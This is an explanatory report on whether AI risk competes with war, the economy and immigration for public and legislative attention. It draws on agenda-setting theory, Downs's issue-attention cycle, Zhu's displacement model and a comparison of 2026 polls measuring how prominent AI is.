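# Competition between AI risk and war, the economy and immigration for public attention

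## Public arenas and the argument that AI risk will be crowded out

"AI risk" covers the possible harms of artificial intelligence that people want someone to act on, from lost jobs to the loss of human control over very capable systems. "Catastrophic AI risk" means only the most severe of these harms. Whether governments act on AI risk depends partly on how much attention it gets from journalists, voters and legislators, who also have wars, recessions, prices and immigration to think about.

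Since at least the early 1970s, researchers in sociology, political science and communication have studied how issues gain and lose public attention. They worked mostly on older subjects, such as pollution, and disagree about why interest in a problem fades. Their theories support two opposite forecasts for AI through 2030. The first is that the next war or recession will push AI off front pages and legislative calendars, however worried people are about it. The second is that the larger issues will draw attention to AI, because people will come to see it as part of what is happening to their jobs, bills or security.

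### Agendas, salience and opinion

A town might have a dangerous road junction and a primary school that the county wants to close. The local paper leads with the school for a month and mentions the junction once. When a pollster asks residents to name the town's main problem, most say the school. The council spends two evenings on the school and ten minutes on the junction. The paper's coverage is the media agenda, the residents' answers are the public agenda, and how the council spends its meetings is the policy agenda. The three often move together, but the council could still fix the junction quietly because its insurer complained.

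Now suppose that nine in ten residents think the junction is dangerous and want a traffic light there. Their opinion is close to unanimous, but the junction has almost no salience, which is how prominent an issue is in people's minds. Similarly, a survey in which most people favour stricter rules for AI is evidence about their opinion, but it doesn't show whether any of them would bring up AI unasked.

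Pollsters often measure salience with the most-important-problem question, which asks people to name the country's main problem without offering a list. The communication researcher Zhu (1992) used such answers in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* and divided the process more finely, into five agendas. Interest groups raise issues, news organisations select and amplify some of them, audiences take in fewer still, individual policymakers rank what reaches them, and the government as a whole decides through its budget which to fund. Each stage has room for fewer issues than the one before. Zhu regards the audience's limits as the most fundamental, because the number of issues the public can follow at once ultimately limits the whole system.

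### The public-arenas model

The best-known account of this competition is *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), in which the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk treat public attention as a scarce resource. They argue that the severity of a condition does not determine how much attention it gets. Activists, officials, scientists and companies all promote problems, each with their own preferred definition, and most of these efforts fail. "Issues compete" is shorthand for this contest among their promoters.

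Problems compete for attention in public arenas, which are institutions where people present problems and other people decide which to take up. Maratea's *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems* gives the original list of arenas, which includes legislatures, courts, the news media and election campaigns, but also the cinema, made-for-TV movies, direct mail, religious organisations, professional societies and private foundations.

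Every arena has a carrying capacity, meaning the number of problems it can attend to in a given period. A newspaper is limited by its column inches, a congressional committee by the number of hearings it can hold, and a foundation by its discretionary income. Zhu reports that in the early 1990s an American network newscast ran about 22 minutes without commercials and had room for 12 to 15 stories, while the front page of *The New York Times* regularly held seven or eight. An editor who wanted to add a ninth story to that page had to remove another.

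Individuals also have a carrying capacity, limited by time, mental effort and emotion. Zhu cites studies in which people could name as many important issues as they liked and still averaged no more than four or five. Hilgartner and Bosk divide emotional concern into "master status", which covers the problems that affect a person directly, and "surplus compassion", which is whatever concern remains for other people's problems and may be very little. Zhu notes that people generally care less about international problems when the national economy is in a downturn. The emotional limit could help or hinder attention to AI, depending on the problem. A translator who is losing clients to software has a master-status problem, but for most people at most times, concern about losing human control over future systems depends on surplus compassion.

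With so little room, someone has to choose, and Maratea sets out five principles that govern the choice:

- Drama. Promoters need to present the problem vividly and persuasively.
- Novelty. They have to keep finding new angles in current events, because an arena full of the same message reaches saturation.
- Political and economic backing. A problem has an advantage when powerful interests adopt it.
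- Fit with the arena. A television producer needs pictures, and a judge needs a plaintiff.
- Cultural fit. Claims that connect with broad existing preoccupations find a readier audience.

Hilgartner and Bosk argue that feedback between linked arenas makes a problem that gains attention in one more likely to gain it in others. Maratea gives the example of political blogs in the 2000s. Most had very few readers, but journalists looked through a few prominent ones to gauge the range of opinion, and politicians treated those few as insider publications, so a claim could move from a blog to the press and then to officials.

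This kind of growth is limited by the same finite capacities, and also by the need for sustained drama. The political scientist Danny Hayes, in a passage in The Monkey Cage's *Mass Shootings, Gun Control, and Short Attention Spans* (2012), says that a mass shooting sets off a surge of news coverage, which then falls unless new events keep drawing journalists back. He adds that journalists find it hard to build a compelling narrative around consensus. Agreement about a problem can therefore put it at a disadvantage.

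The result is a steep hierarchy of problems. As Geels and Penna (2015) summarize it, a few reach "celebrity status", a larger number get some attention because professionals and activists work to sustain it, and most stay on the margins.

A case from biotechnology shows most of these steps in an emerging technology. Nisbet and Huge (2006), in *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate*, describe the case of StarLink, a genetically modified corn that American regulators had approved only for animal feed. In 2000 the environmentalist Larry Bohlen suspected it had got into human food. He sent taco shells to a laboratory, which found StarLink in them. He then searched a newspaper database for a reporter likely to be receptive. *The Washington Post* ran the story on September 18. Kraft recalled the shells four days later, which led *The New York Times* to cover the story. Other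 food companies had to recall products too, and StarLink's developer, Aventis, lost an estimated $100 million.

Press attention to plant biotechnology reached a historic peak but was still modest compared with other food and science stories of the time. The discovery had come late in a very close presidential race, and the dispute over the Florida vote count overshadowed the political fallout. Public concern barely moved, and regulation changed incrementally at most. Nisbet and Huge attribute this only partly to the timing. Editors had assigned the story mainly to business and science reporters, who covered it as an industry and regulatory matter, as newspapers had covered the technology for decades before the recount.

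Carrying capacity still matters online because the internet removed the limit on space but not the limit on people's time. Zhu, writing when CNN's 24-hour news was new, already doubted that more output meant more issues, and he thought it even less likely that audiences would follow more of them. Maratea reaches a similar view of blogs. He cites figures showing that almost 90 percent of them received fewer than 100 hits a day while a handful averaged over 100,000, so readers had in effect recreated a front page by concentrating on a few blogs. His evidence dates from around 2006, before social media feeds took their present form.

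### Downs's issue-attention cycle

An older theory explains the fading of public interest with no rival issue at all. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, wrote soon after the first Earth Day, when American concern about the environment was rising, and he expected it to decline. He thought that public attention to many domestic problems goes through five stages, nearly always in the same order:

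1. The pre-problem stage. A bad condition exists and some experts or interest groups may be alarmed, but the public has not noticed. Conditions are usually worse now than they will be when the public does notice. Downs's examples were American poverty, malnutrition and racism.
2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm. Dramatic events wake the public up, and people are confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
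3. Realisation of the cost. People learn that a real solution would take a great deal of money and would require sacrifices from large groups.
4. Gradual decline of interest. Some people get discouraged, others feel threatened by the changes on offer, and others are bored.
5. The post-problem stage. The issue goes into a long limbo, with occasional returns of interest.

Simonpoli (2023), in a student guide to the theory, lists three traits of problems that go through this cycle. The problem hurts a minority far more than it hurts most people. It is caused by arrangements that significantly benefit a majority or a powerful few. It also isn't exciting for long enough to hold an audience that consumes news partly as entertainment. Some AI harms have these traits and others may not. Voice-cloning fraud hurts a minority, for instance, but a wave of white-collar layoffs could hurt so many people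 that the public would be unlikely to get bored. Catastrophic AI risk does not fit the theory neatly, because Downs described conditions that already existed and most of the harm from this risk lies in the future.

In Hilgartner and Bosk's public-arenas model, a problem loses its place largely because something else takes it, whereas in Downs's cycle the decline begins with disappointment and would happen even without other news. A newer issue has usually appeared by the fourth stage of Downs's cycle, as Simonpoli notes, and its novelty speeds the decline but does not start it. Nisbet and Huge report that many researchers criticize Downs for overlooking the influence of competing issues, saying too little about the mechanisms behind the cycle, and neglecting the link between how much attention an issue gets and how people define it.

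Both theories can explain the same change in attention. The Conversation's *Cycle of silence* describes Richard Thomas's comparison of the BBC and ITV ten o'clock news in 2007 and 2014. Attention to the economy had grown significantly, and environmental issues had almost disappeared. With a financial crisis in between, this may well have been displacement, in which one issue loses attention because another gains it. But viewers and editors could also have tired of the environment after its high point around 2007, as Downs would have expected, and economic news could have filled the gap. Data from only two years can't distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters for AI because, if Downs is right, peace and steady growth until 2030 would not keep AI risk in the news.

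Downs thought problems that have been through the cycle almost always get more attention on average than they did before it, and that the agencies and programmes set up during the period of enthusiasm tend to outlast it. He also thought parts of a fading problem can become attached to another problem that later dominates public attention.

### The crowding-out argument in five premises

The forecast that larger issues will crowd out AI risk borrows from both theories, mostly from the public-arenas model. Written out, it runs as follows:

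1. Attention is limited, for people and for institutions.
2. AI risk draws on the same attention as war, the economy and immigration, so their gain is its loss.
3. When they compete, those issues usually win.
4. They will flare up again before 2030.
5. When AI risk loses attention, policy on AI changes as a result.

The conclusion is that events unrelated to AI will make AI policy through 2030 worse, or at least different. The argument fails if any one of its five premises is false.

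It is hard to deny that people's attention is limited, but the argument that AI risk will be crowded out also depends on those limits not expanding. Evidence that they do expand would be people naming more issues over time in polls that allow several answers, or a legislature adding committees and staff and dealing with more subjects each session. The usual poll question cannot test this. If each person may give only one answer, the shares add up to 100 percent, so a rise in one issue's share must lower the combined share of the others. Zhu mentions critics who complained that limiting people to one or two answers creates an artificially small agenda.

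The claim that AI shares a pool with the larger issues is stronger than the claim that attention is limited, and one can state it precisely. Zhu's model of displacement does so:

ΔP = b × Σ(M × Q_i) − c × Σ(N_i × P)

Here P is the share of the public that names the main issue as most important, M is the news coverage of that issue, Q_i is the share that names competing issue i, and N_i is the coverage of issue i. All values on the right-hand side are from the previous period. The first term is recruitment, in which coverage of the main issue attracts people who were concerned about something else. The second is defection, in which coverage of competing issues draws away people who were concerned about the main one. The coefficients b and c give the strength of these two effects, and the change in P is recruitment minus defection.

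Suppose that 3 percent of people name a minor issue, 30 percent name its only rival, and the two pulls are equally strong. Under the equation, the minor issue holds steady with only a tenth of the rival's coverage, because it has few people to lose and many to win. It can lose at most three points to defection. If war or recession does crowd out such an issue, most of the damage will be lost growth, which would not be visible in a flat poll series. To detect it, a researcher would have to show that salience rose more slowly when rivals were in the news than it otherwise would have.

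Zhu tested the model on the federal budget deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the recession between June 1990 and April 1991, using sixteen national polls, the front page of *The New York Times* and the evening news of three networks. He found both mutual competition and one-way attraction among the issues. An early version of the test suggested that the usual method, which looks at one issue in isolation, had overstated the effect of coverage on salience by 30 to 78 percent. Evidence that AI does not share a pool of attention with war, prices or immigration would be that its coverage and salience are unrelated to theirs once other causes are accounted for, or rise along with them.

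The selection principles give reasons to expect that war, the economy and immigration will usually win more attention than AI risk. War supplies drama daily, prices and jobs are among the concerns of nearly everyone's master status, and immigration has strong political backing and cultural resonance. Whether the pattern actually occurs still has to be shown. Cases in which AI kept or gained public attention during a war or a downturn would count against it, especially if they lasted for months. Signs that AI has come to affect people's own work and income would also count against it, since attention to AI would then no longer depend on surplus compassion.

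The premise about recurrence looks like the safest of the five, but it requires more than it seems to. Wars, price rises and disputes over immigration occur in most years, so AI already gets its current attention alongside them. For the argument to hold, these issues must become more prominent than they are now and stay that way long enough to matter. A crisis that fills the news for three weeks may not affect a bill that takes two years to pass. Evidence against this premise would therefore be either a period of calm or a series of crises so brief that AI regains attention after each one.

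The last premise links media coverage and public opinion to law. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) provides some support for it. The study compared the salience of issues in American public opinion with changes in the organisation of government, and found that reorganisation was busiest during the peak of public concern or immediately after it. On this evidence, an issue that never peaks would miss its best chance of getting a government agency.

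But a good deal of policy is made without public attention. Maratea distinguishes insiders, who have established ties to policymakers and can press their claims in private, from outsiders, who need the mass media to be heard. Nisbet and Huge add that administrative bodies tend to give industry and scientists special access and to decide things incrementally, while legislatures admit a wider range of groups and more open conflict. When the public stops paying attention to a technical subject, policymaking on it may continue with fewer participants. Lost attention would then change who decides, and perhaps in whose favour, even if the number of decisions stayed the same. Evidence that AI laws and rules advanced at the same pace and in the same direction whether or not AI was in the news would count against the premise. A surge of attention that produced no policy would also weaken it, and StarLink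 came close to that.

### The rival claim: attachment

Attachment means presenting an issue as part of a more prominent one, so that it shares that issue's attention. People who expect AI to gain this way can accept that attention is limited and that war and the economy usually win the competition for it, but they dispute that AI must lose when this happens. Climate change offers a precedent. Scientists' warnings about global warming drew little public notice until the extraordinary heat and drought of the summer of 1988, when they drew a great deal. Maratea reports that claims are more likely to win acceptance when they "piggyback" on dramatic real events, but that audiences become less receptive once their concern about the event eases.

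Recession and war could then draw attention to AI as well as away from it. A union leader can argue in a downturn that AI is taking jobs, and a senator can ask during a war who controls AI targeting systems. Such efforts could still fail in ways that polls and news archives would show. Coverage that links AI to unemployment might raise concern about unemployment but not about AI. Or the link might hold only while the larger issue is prominent, so that attention to AI falls with it.

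Even successfully attaching an issue to a larger one has a drawback, because the issue tends to take on the larger one's definition of what the problem is, who causes it and what would solve it. If AI reaches a legislature as an unemployment problem, the natural remedies are retraining and benefits, and legislators could pass both without discussing catastrophic AI risk.

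## How prominent AI is: polls that give different answers

American polls from the autumn of 2026 put the prominence of AI anywhere from 1 percent to 56 percent, mostly because they asked different questions. The low figure comes from people who named the country's main problem in their own words. The high figure comes from people who had just voted and said how much data centers had counted in their choice for Congress. Testing the crowding-out argument requires knowing how much attention AI has to lose, and these polls give very different starting points.

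### What Gallup's 1 percent contains

Gallup (2026) asks a random sample of adults by telephone, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Respondents may name more than one problem. In July 2026, Gallup interviewed 1,200 adults, and the answers added up to 133 percent, an average of about 1.3 answers per person.

Gallup then sorts the answers into categories. Its table for 2026 has 48 named categories, and none is for AI. The nearest is "advancement of computers/technology". Less than half a percent of adults gave an answer of this kind in May, June and July, and 1 percent did in August and September. In September, 30 percent named the government or poor leadership, 13 percent the cost of living, 10 percent immigration and 7 percent the war in the Middle East.

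The rise between July and August means very little. Ignoring weighting, in a sample of 1,200, five or fewer respondents are reported as less than half a percent and six to seventeen as 1 percent, so one extra respondent can change the published figure. An earlier Gallup table shows that the category also reached 1 percent in December 2025 and April 2026 and fell back both times.

It is harder to say how many people had AI in mind. Some of the 1 percent may have been complaining about phones or social media. Others may have mentioned AI but been counted in another category. "AI is going to take my son's job" could go under technology or unemployment. A complaint that data centers are pushing up the electricity bill could go under the cost of living, and one about technology billionaires in Washington could go under poor leadership.

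Any answers about AI that Gallup didn't file under technology are most likely to be under unemployment or jobs, which 1 percent of adults named in September, or "other non-economic", which accounted for 5 percent. If everyone in all three categories had meant AI, it would have reached about 7 percent, still less than immigration. The real figure is probably far lower. Gallup prints separate lines for subjects that almost nobody mentions, such as infrastructure, so it seems unlikely that it would leave a large block of AI answers under "other". The 7 percent estimate doesn't cover AI answers filed under prices or the economy in general, which many more people named. To settle the matter, Gallup would have to count every answer that mentions AI, whatever its category.

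Other pollsters group answers into broader categories. In June RMG Research asked 2,000 registered voters to state the most important political issue in a few words, and Napolitan News Service (2026) published the results in eleven categories plus "other". Climate has its own category, at 1 percent, but AI does not. Any voters who said "AI" must be in the 6 percent under "other" or in a broader category such as the economy, so the table doesn't show whether anyone mentioned AI.

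### Ratings from a list

Polls that name each issue and ask people to rate its importance give much higher figures. For its October report on the midterm elections, Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters about 16 issues, and 44 percent called AI very important to their vote, compared with 84 percent for the economy and 59 percent for immigration. AI ranked eleventh, one point behind gun policy and one point ahead of the size and scope of the federal government. Among supporters of Democratic candidates, 54 percent called AI very important, level with immigration, compared with 34 percent of those supporting Republican candidates.

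Other issues also lose most of their support when pollsters don't prompt for them. The table compares the two questions, using Gallup's figures for all adults and Pew's for registered voters.

| Issue | Gallup, September: named unprompted (%) | Pew Research Center, October: very important to vote (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Economy (for Gallup, all economic problems) | 31 | 84 |
| Healthcare | 3 | 68 |
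| Education | 1 | 62 |
| Immigration | 10 | 59 |
| Abortion | 1 | 46 |
| Guns | under 0.5 | 45 |
| AI (for Gallup, computers and technology) | 1 | 44 |
| Environment and climate | 1 | 41 |

The gap between 1 and 44 percent for AI looks normal for an issue that many people care about but few put first, and it doesn't prove that concern about AI is shallow. Education also gets 1 percent in the open question, and few people would take that to mean Americans don't care about schools. The order of issues changes between the polls too. Healthcare is ahead of immigration on Pew's list, but in Gallup's answers three times as many people name immigration as healthcare.

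The polls differ partly because Pew let voters rate any number of issues very important, while Gallup's question would give the same voter one or two answers. The percentages on Pew's list add up to 823, so the average registered voter called about eight of the 16 issues very important. The average issue scored about 51 percent, and AI scored somewhat below that.

Results also depend on the rating scale. Some pollsters let people call an issue "extremely" important, and fewer choose that than choose "very" when "very" is the top answer. Metro Weekly's *Gender Identity Ranks Last Among Voter Priorities in CNN Poll* (2026) reports that 50 percent of registered voters in CNN's September poll called immigration extremely important to their vote. About 40 percent did in Gallup's October poll of voting issues, as UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections* relays from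 The Hill. With Pew's 59 percent, the three results for immigration span 19 points within about a month. Polls that use the same label can also differ. The economy was extremely important to 68 percent in CNN's poll and 50 percent in Gallup's, though the margins of error are only about four points each. Gallup interviewed everyone by telephone and CNN's pollster worked partly online, which may explain some of the difference.

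Gallup's October poll would be the natural comparison for its open question, but it may not have asked about AI. The poll covered eleven issues, of which UA.News names six: the economy, healthcare, the war in Iran, immigration, crime and climate change. Climate change came last, with 29 percent of voters calling it extremely important. If AI was among the other five, at least 29 percent said the same about it. If Gallup chose not to include AI, the poll provides no evidence of how important voters consider it.

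How a poll names an issue can matter as much as the scale it uses. Emerson College Polling asked voters about "AI regulation" in September, and NDTV reports that it scored just behind immigration and gas prices, with the war in Iran first. On Pew's list, AI was 15 points behind immigration. Emerson's method resembles Pew's, since its questions of this type have people rate how important each of a series of issues is to their vote, as Emerson College Polling's *Vance Leads GOP Field While Democrats Hold Midterm Edge* describes for February. But candidates can promise regulation, and voters might find it easier to connect to their vote than "artificial intelligence". Emerson listed data centers separately, and they ranked lower nationally than AI regulation.

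### The exit polls

The figures rose again after the November 3 election. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report from NBC's exit poll that 23 percent of voters called data centers "crucial" to their congressional vote and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor, for a total of 56 percent. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise reports that AI data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most crucial issue.

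These two findings probably come from the same interviews. CBS News (2025) reported that one company, SSRS, had polled voters for ABC, the Associated Press, CBS, CNN, Fox News and NBC together. If they kept that arrangement in 2026, any of them that publishes the 23 and 33 percent figures is using the same data.

The reports also differ on what voters were rating. Nazzaro and Frazin write "data centers", and CBS writes "AI data centers". The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, which takes the figure from the news service Stateline, writes "AI and data centers". A man who objects to a huge building next to his farm can call data centers crucial without having any view of AI. But CBS News finds that voters who think AI does more harm than good oppose a data center in their community, while those who expect AI to help society are more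 open to one. Answers about data centers are therefore some evidence of attitudes toward AI, though weaker evidence than answers about AI itself.

Pew's 44 percent is not comparable with the exit poll's 56 percent or with the 23 percent who said "crucial," so the figures don't show that AI gained ground in the last month of the campaign or that it lost half its support. Pew asked registered voters about AI, and some of them did not go on to vote. The exit poll asked voters about data centers, on a different scale, just after a campaign in which candidates in Ohio, Texas and elsewhere had talked about data centers for months.

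### Why all the figures can be right

The political scientist Christopher Wlezien argued in *On the Salience of Political Issues* (2005) that the most-important-problem question mixes how much an issue matters to people with how badly things are going on it. A person may care a great deal about clean drinking water and never name it, because the water is clean. Replacing "problem" with "issue" doesn't help much, since Jennings and Wlezien found in 2011 that the two wordings get largely the same answers. American polls from June 2026 fit this finding. The economy got 32 percent when RMG asked for an issue and 36 percent when Gallup asked for a problem, while immigration got 8 and 9 percent.

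Gallup's figures for the Middle East show how strongly the answers depend on current events. In early February 2026, less than half a percent of adults named war there as the main problem. In April, when the United States was fighting Iran, 8 percent did. The war explains this rise better than any change in how much Americans value peace.

The same reasoning lowers AI's figure in the open question. Gallup asks about a problem facing this country today. Someone who expects very capable AI systems to become uncontrollable in the 2030s is worried about a later problem that faces every country, so they could sincerely answer "prices". This wording puts catastrophic AI risk at a disadvantage, but not lost jobs or rising power bills. Pew's question doesn't have this restriction, because something that hasn't happened yet can still be important to a person's vote.

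The gap also has an arithmetical cause. Suppose every voter ranks AI fourth, behind prices, healthcare and the conduct of the government. If an open question takes only one or two answers, no one will name AI, but if people rate a list of issues and call their top eight very important, 100 percent will include it. The results would differ even if everyone answered truthfully and held the same views in both polls.

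Results differ less, but still differ, when a poll asks the same people for both the most important problem and their top three. The September survey in Strength In Numbers' *Poll* (2026) found that 38 percent of Americans named prices or inflation as the single most important problem, and 59 percent put it in their top three. That is a 21-point gain even for the leading issue. An issue that many people rank third would gain far more relative to its initial share.

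### One voter, three answers

A hypothetical bookkeeper in a small Ohio city pays more for groceries and electricity than she did a year ago, and this bothers her more than anything else in politics. She thinks badly of the people running the country. She also worries about her mother's health insurance and the software that has started to process invoices at her firm. A company wants to build a data center outside the city.

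A woman whom Gallup asks in September to name the country's most important problem might say prices, and then that nobody in Washington seems to be in charge. Gallup would count the first answer under the cost of living and the second under poor leadership, and neither as a mention of AI.

Two weeks later she answers Pew's questions. Like the average voter, she marks eight issues as very important. One of them is AI, because of the invoices, so she is among the 44 percent who rate it very important.

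A voter might tell an exit pollster on November 3 that data centers were a major factor in her vote for Congress. The candidates in her district argued about one outside the city, and she expects it to raise her next power bill. But she would have called only prices "crucial." The word "major" therefore puts her in the 33 percent, while "crucial" would have left her out of the 23 percent, even though her views are the same.

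Her brother would give a different set of answers. He has read about loss of control and thinks there is a fair chance that AI will end very badly within fifteen years. When Gallup asks about today, he names the war. On Pew's list he marks AI as very important. He doesn't object to data centers as buildings and tells the exit pollster that they were a minor issue. Only Pew's question captures his concern about AI, and his answer to it is identical to his sister's.

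Suppose a worker loses her job and her firm gives AI as the reason. When Gallup next polls her, she says "jobs" and adds that AI is taking them. AI is her main concern, but Gallup could well record her answer as unemployment. Pew's autumn figures suggest that many people share her worries. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public's Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) reports that half of adults are very concerned about the role of AI in the economy, and 48 percent are very concerned about people who want work and can't find it, up from 29 percent in October 2022. If those two worries merge, polls will record a good part of the attention to AI as attention to the economy.

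### Which measure suits which premise

Gallup's open question allows several answers, so it fits the premise that attention is limited. Ratings from a list don't show how issues compete for attention, because a voter can call all 16 very important.

The claim that AI competes with war, prices and immigration for public attention is the hardest to test with existing polls. The open-ended question suits the test in principle because people have to choose, but AI's figure is too small to track. Detecting a fall from 1 percent to half a percent with reasonable confidence would take about 4,700 interviews before the event and as many after it, even with a perfectly random sample. That is roughly four months of Gallup polling on each side, and many crises would be over by then. A question about people's top three problems would be better, if a pollster gave AI its own category and repeated the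 question monthly. Ratings like Pew's would also help if Pew repeated them in the same words. Because they don't force a choice, a drop in AI's rating during a war would be strong evidence that people had come to care less about it. A steady rating would show only that people were still worried about AI, which could still have slipped from third to sixth among their concerns.

An open-ended poll question is the fairest test of the claim that larger issues usually win, and in 2026 those issues led AI by a wide margin, even with a generous upper estimate of 7 percent for AI. Predicting whether concern about them will surge again requires looking at their own history, since AI polls don't measure it. In Gallup's long series, the share of people naming economic problems has varied widely, from 86 percent in February 2009 to 9 percent in January 2021 and 31 percent in September 2026.

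The last premise, that lost attention changes policy, needs evidence about what legislators do, and polls can only show what pressure they are under. The exit poll comes close because it ties an issue to a vote already cast, but that issue is data centers. National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war* reports an October survey by the Associated Press and NORC that asked more directly what Congress should work on. About four in ten registered voters wanted new laws on AI to be a high priority, roughly as many as wanted investigations of the Trump administration. Seven in ten said the same of ending the war with Iran, and eight in ten of lowering the cost of living.

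## Whether one issue's gain is another's loss

The crowding-out argument assumes that public attention is limited and that AI risk competes for it with war, the economy and immigration. Too few people name AI in open-ended polls to test the second assumption directly, so the evidence comes from issues that many people name, such as the Gulf War in 1990, climate change during the COVID-19 pandemic, and immigration at the start of the 2026 war with Iran. Some of these issues lost attention while a competing issue was in the news, but others held steady or gained.

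### The deficit, the Gulf War and the recession

In Zhu's model of displacement, news about an issue recruits people who had named a different one, and news about the rivals draws people away again. He tested it on three issues, which requires three equations. The equation for the federal deficit is:

ΔD = b₁(M_D × W) + b₂(M_D × R) − c₁(M_W × D) − c₂(M_R × D)

D, W and R are the shares of the public who name the deficit, the war and the recession as the main problem. M_D, M_W and M_R are the numbers of news stories about each. All the values on the right side of the equation are from the previous week. The first two terms are recruitment to the deficit from the war and the recession, and the last two are defection from the deficit to them. The equations for W and R have the same form. Anyone who moves from the war to the deficit counts as a loss in the equation for W and a gain in the equation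 for D, so the system describes six movements. If attention is zero-sum, all six coefficients should be positive.

| News about | Should win people who had named | Coefficient | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficit | War | about 0.53 | yes |
| War | Deficit | about 0.47 | yes |
| Deficit | Recession | −0.10 | yes |
| War | Recession | −0.11 | yes |
| Recession | Deficit | 0.05 | no |
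| Recession | War | about 0.2 | no |

The deficit and the Gulf War did compete for public attention, with nearly equal strength but at different times. War news drew attention away from the deficit after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and again when the allied build-up made fighting look imminent. In October, around a federal government shutdown, deficit news drew attention away from the war.

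By contrast, the two negative coefficients for the recession mean that news about the deficit or the war increased concern about it. Zhu's explanation is that reporters who covered the deficit or the war often speculated about the damage to the economy, so a story about troops in Saudi Arabia could also be about the recession.

Zhu concludes that competition is the norm because four of the six coefficients have the predicted sign. But two of those four are too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and both coefficients with the opposite sign are significant, so the theory correctly predicted the sign of two of the four significant coefficients.

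The data also limit what the test can show. Zhu had sixteen polls for 48 weeks and filled the gaps by drawing straight lines between them, so at least two-thirds of his weekly opinion figures are estimates. The three issues accounted for only 40 percent of people's answers, and the model assumes that nobody moved between these three and the rest. He also warns that his totals may not describe individuals. If some people stopped naming the deficit and had no opinion, while others who previously had no opinion started naming the war, the totals would look like displacement even though nobody had switched from one issue to the other.

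Zhu treats zero-sum competition as a general rule with exceptions. As one exception, he cites a study of news about AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases, which found that coverage of one either had no effect on coverage of the others or rose with it.

### Whether the public agenda has grown

If people could follow more issues than they used to, a new one like AI might gain attention without displacing another. *Measuring the Volatility of the Political agenda in Public Opinion and News Media* (Camargo, John and colleagues, 2021) defines three measures that researchers use to describe the agenda. Capacity is the number of issues on the agenda at one time. Diversity is how evenly attention is spread across them. Volatility is usually the speed at which issues come and go.

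In 1995, Maxwell McCombs and Zhu calculated the capacity, diversity and volatility of the public agenda from Americans' answers to the most-important-problem question. Camargo and colleagues' summary of the results says that diversity and volatility increased from the 1950s to the 1990s, but doesn't report any growth in capacity. Jill Edy and Patrick Meirick updated the work in 2018 and also found a more diverse agenda, but little change in volatility.

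The public agenda can become more diverse without anyone following more issues. Suppose ten people can each name only one problem. In one decade all ten say "the Soviet Union", and in a later one they give ten different answers. Greater diversity is therefore compatible with the first premise, as is the average limit of four or five issues that Zhu reports.

In a diverse public, a few percent of people can keep AI as their main concern while everyone else focuses on prices, without having to win the others over. But the same fragmentation makes it harder for AI, or any other issue, to become the problem that most people agree on. In *A Nation Fragmented* (2019), a study of the public agenda from 1975 to 2014, Edy and Meirick argue that the public agrees less about the country's main problems today than it did in the heyday of broadcast news.

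News coverage might widen the public agenda. Meirick and Edy (2019) point out in *Consensus without focus* that it can give people shared concerns about problems they have never experienced. This matters for catastrophic AI risk, which nobody has experienced in daily life.

The disagreement about speed comes partly from the measure. McCombs and Zhu estimated how long an issue stays above some threshold, using a method from medicine that estimates how long patients survive after a diagnosis. Camargo and colleagues repeat Edy and Meirick's objection that issues, unlike patients, can return after they "die". For example, the war in the Middle East was at or above 5 percent in Gallup's polls from March to May 2026, fell below that in June and July, and was back at 5 percent in August and 7 percent in September. A survival analysis with a 5 percent threshold would record its death in June.

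### Immigration and the war in Gallup's 2026 polls

The start of the war with Iran looks like a simple case of one issue displacing another. Gallup finished its February poll on the 16th, and the United States and Israel attacked Iran on the 28th, according to Gallup's *Government Still Leads as Nation's Top Problem*. The figures below, from Gallup's monthly tables, are percentages of adults.

| Named as the most important problem | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | Jul | Sep |
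|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 10 | 20 | 14 | 11 | 12 | 10 |
| War in the Middle East | 1 | under 0.5 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| War in general | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| All economic problems | 28 | 25 | 32 | 32 | 28 | 31 |
| Fuel and oil prices | under 0.5 | under 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Computers and technology | under 0.5 | under 0.5 | under 0.5 | 1 | under 0.5 | 1 |
| Total of all answers | 140 | 135 | 133 | 134 | 133 | 133 |

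Between February and April, immigration lost nine points, the war in the Middle East gained about eight and economic problems gained seven. The total hardly changed, falling from 135 to 134 percent. If the supply of attention is fixed, this is roughly what one would expect when a war begins and fuel prices rise.

But the share naming immigration had changed just as much without a war. Gallup recorded 19 percent in December, 10 percent in January and 20 percent in February. The drop after February may have been partly a return from an unusually high month. Immigration also did not recover when attention to the war faded. From April to July, the share naming the Middle East fell from 8 to 3 percent, while the share naming immigration rose only from 11 to 12 percent.

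Between February and April, the share of people naming the courts also fell from 6 to 3 percent, elections and democracy from 5 to 2, and national unity from 7 to 4. The largest category, poor leadership, barely changed, from 29 to 28 percent. Gallup interviews different people each month, so nobody can tell from these totals whether the people who had named immigration switched to naming the war, the economy or something else.

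The wording of Gallup's question could itself keep the total steady, which weakens the total as evidence that attention is limited. The question asks for "the most important problem", in the singular, and when answers add up to 134 percent, at least about two-thirds of people have given only one.

Suppose a hundred people each worry about four problems. An interviewer records the first problem each person mentions, and 35 people add a second, for a total of 135 answers. Twenty people say immigration. Then a war starts, and all hundred add it to their worries without dropping any. Nine of the 20 now say the war instead of immigration. Mentions of immigration have fallen from 20 to 11 percent and the total is still 135, but just as many people worry about immigration as before.

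A pollster who recorded only one or two answers from each person would create the same pattern. Gallup's total was 140 percent in January, so 135 is not a rigid limit. But we can't tell from the totals whether people care about a limited number of problems or only mention a limited number to an interviewer. To find out, a pollster would have to interview the same people before and after a crisis, let them name every problem that concerned them, and ask how concerned they were about each.

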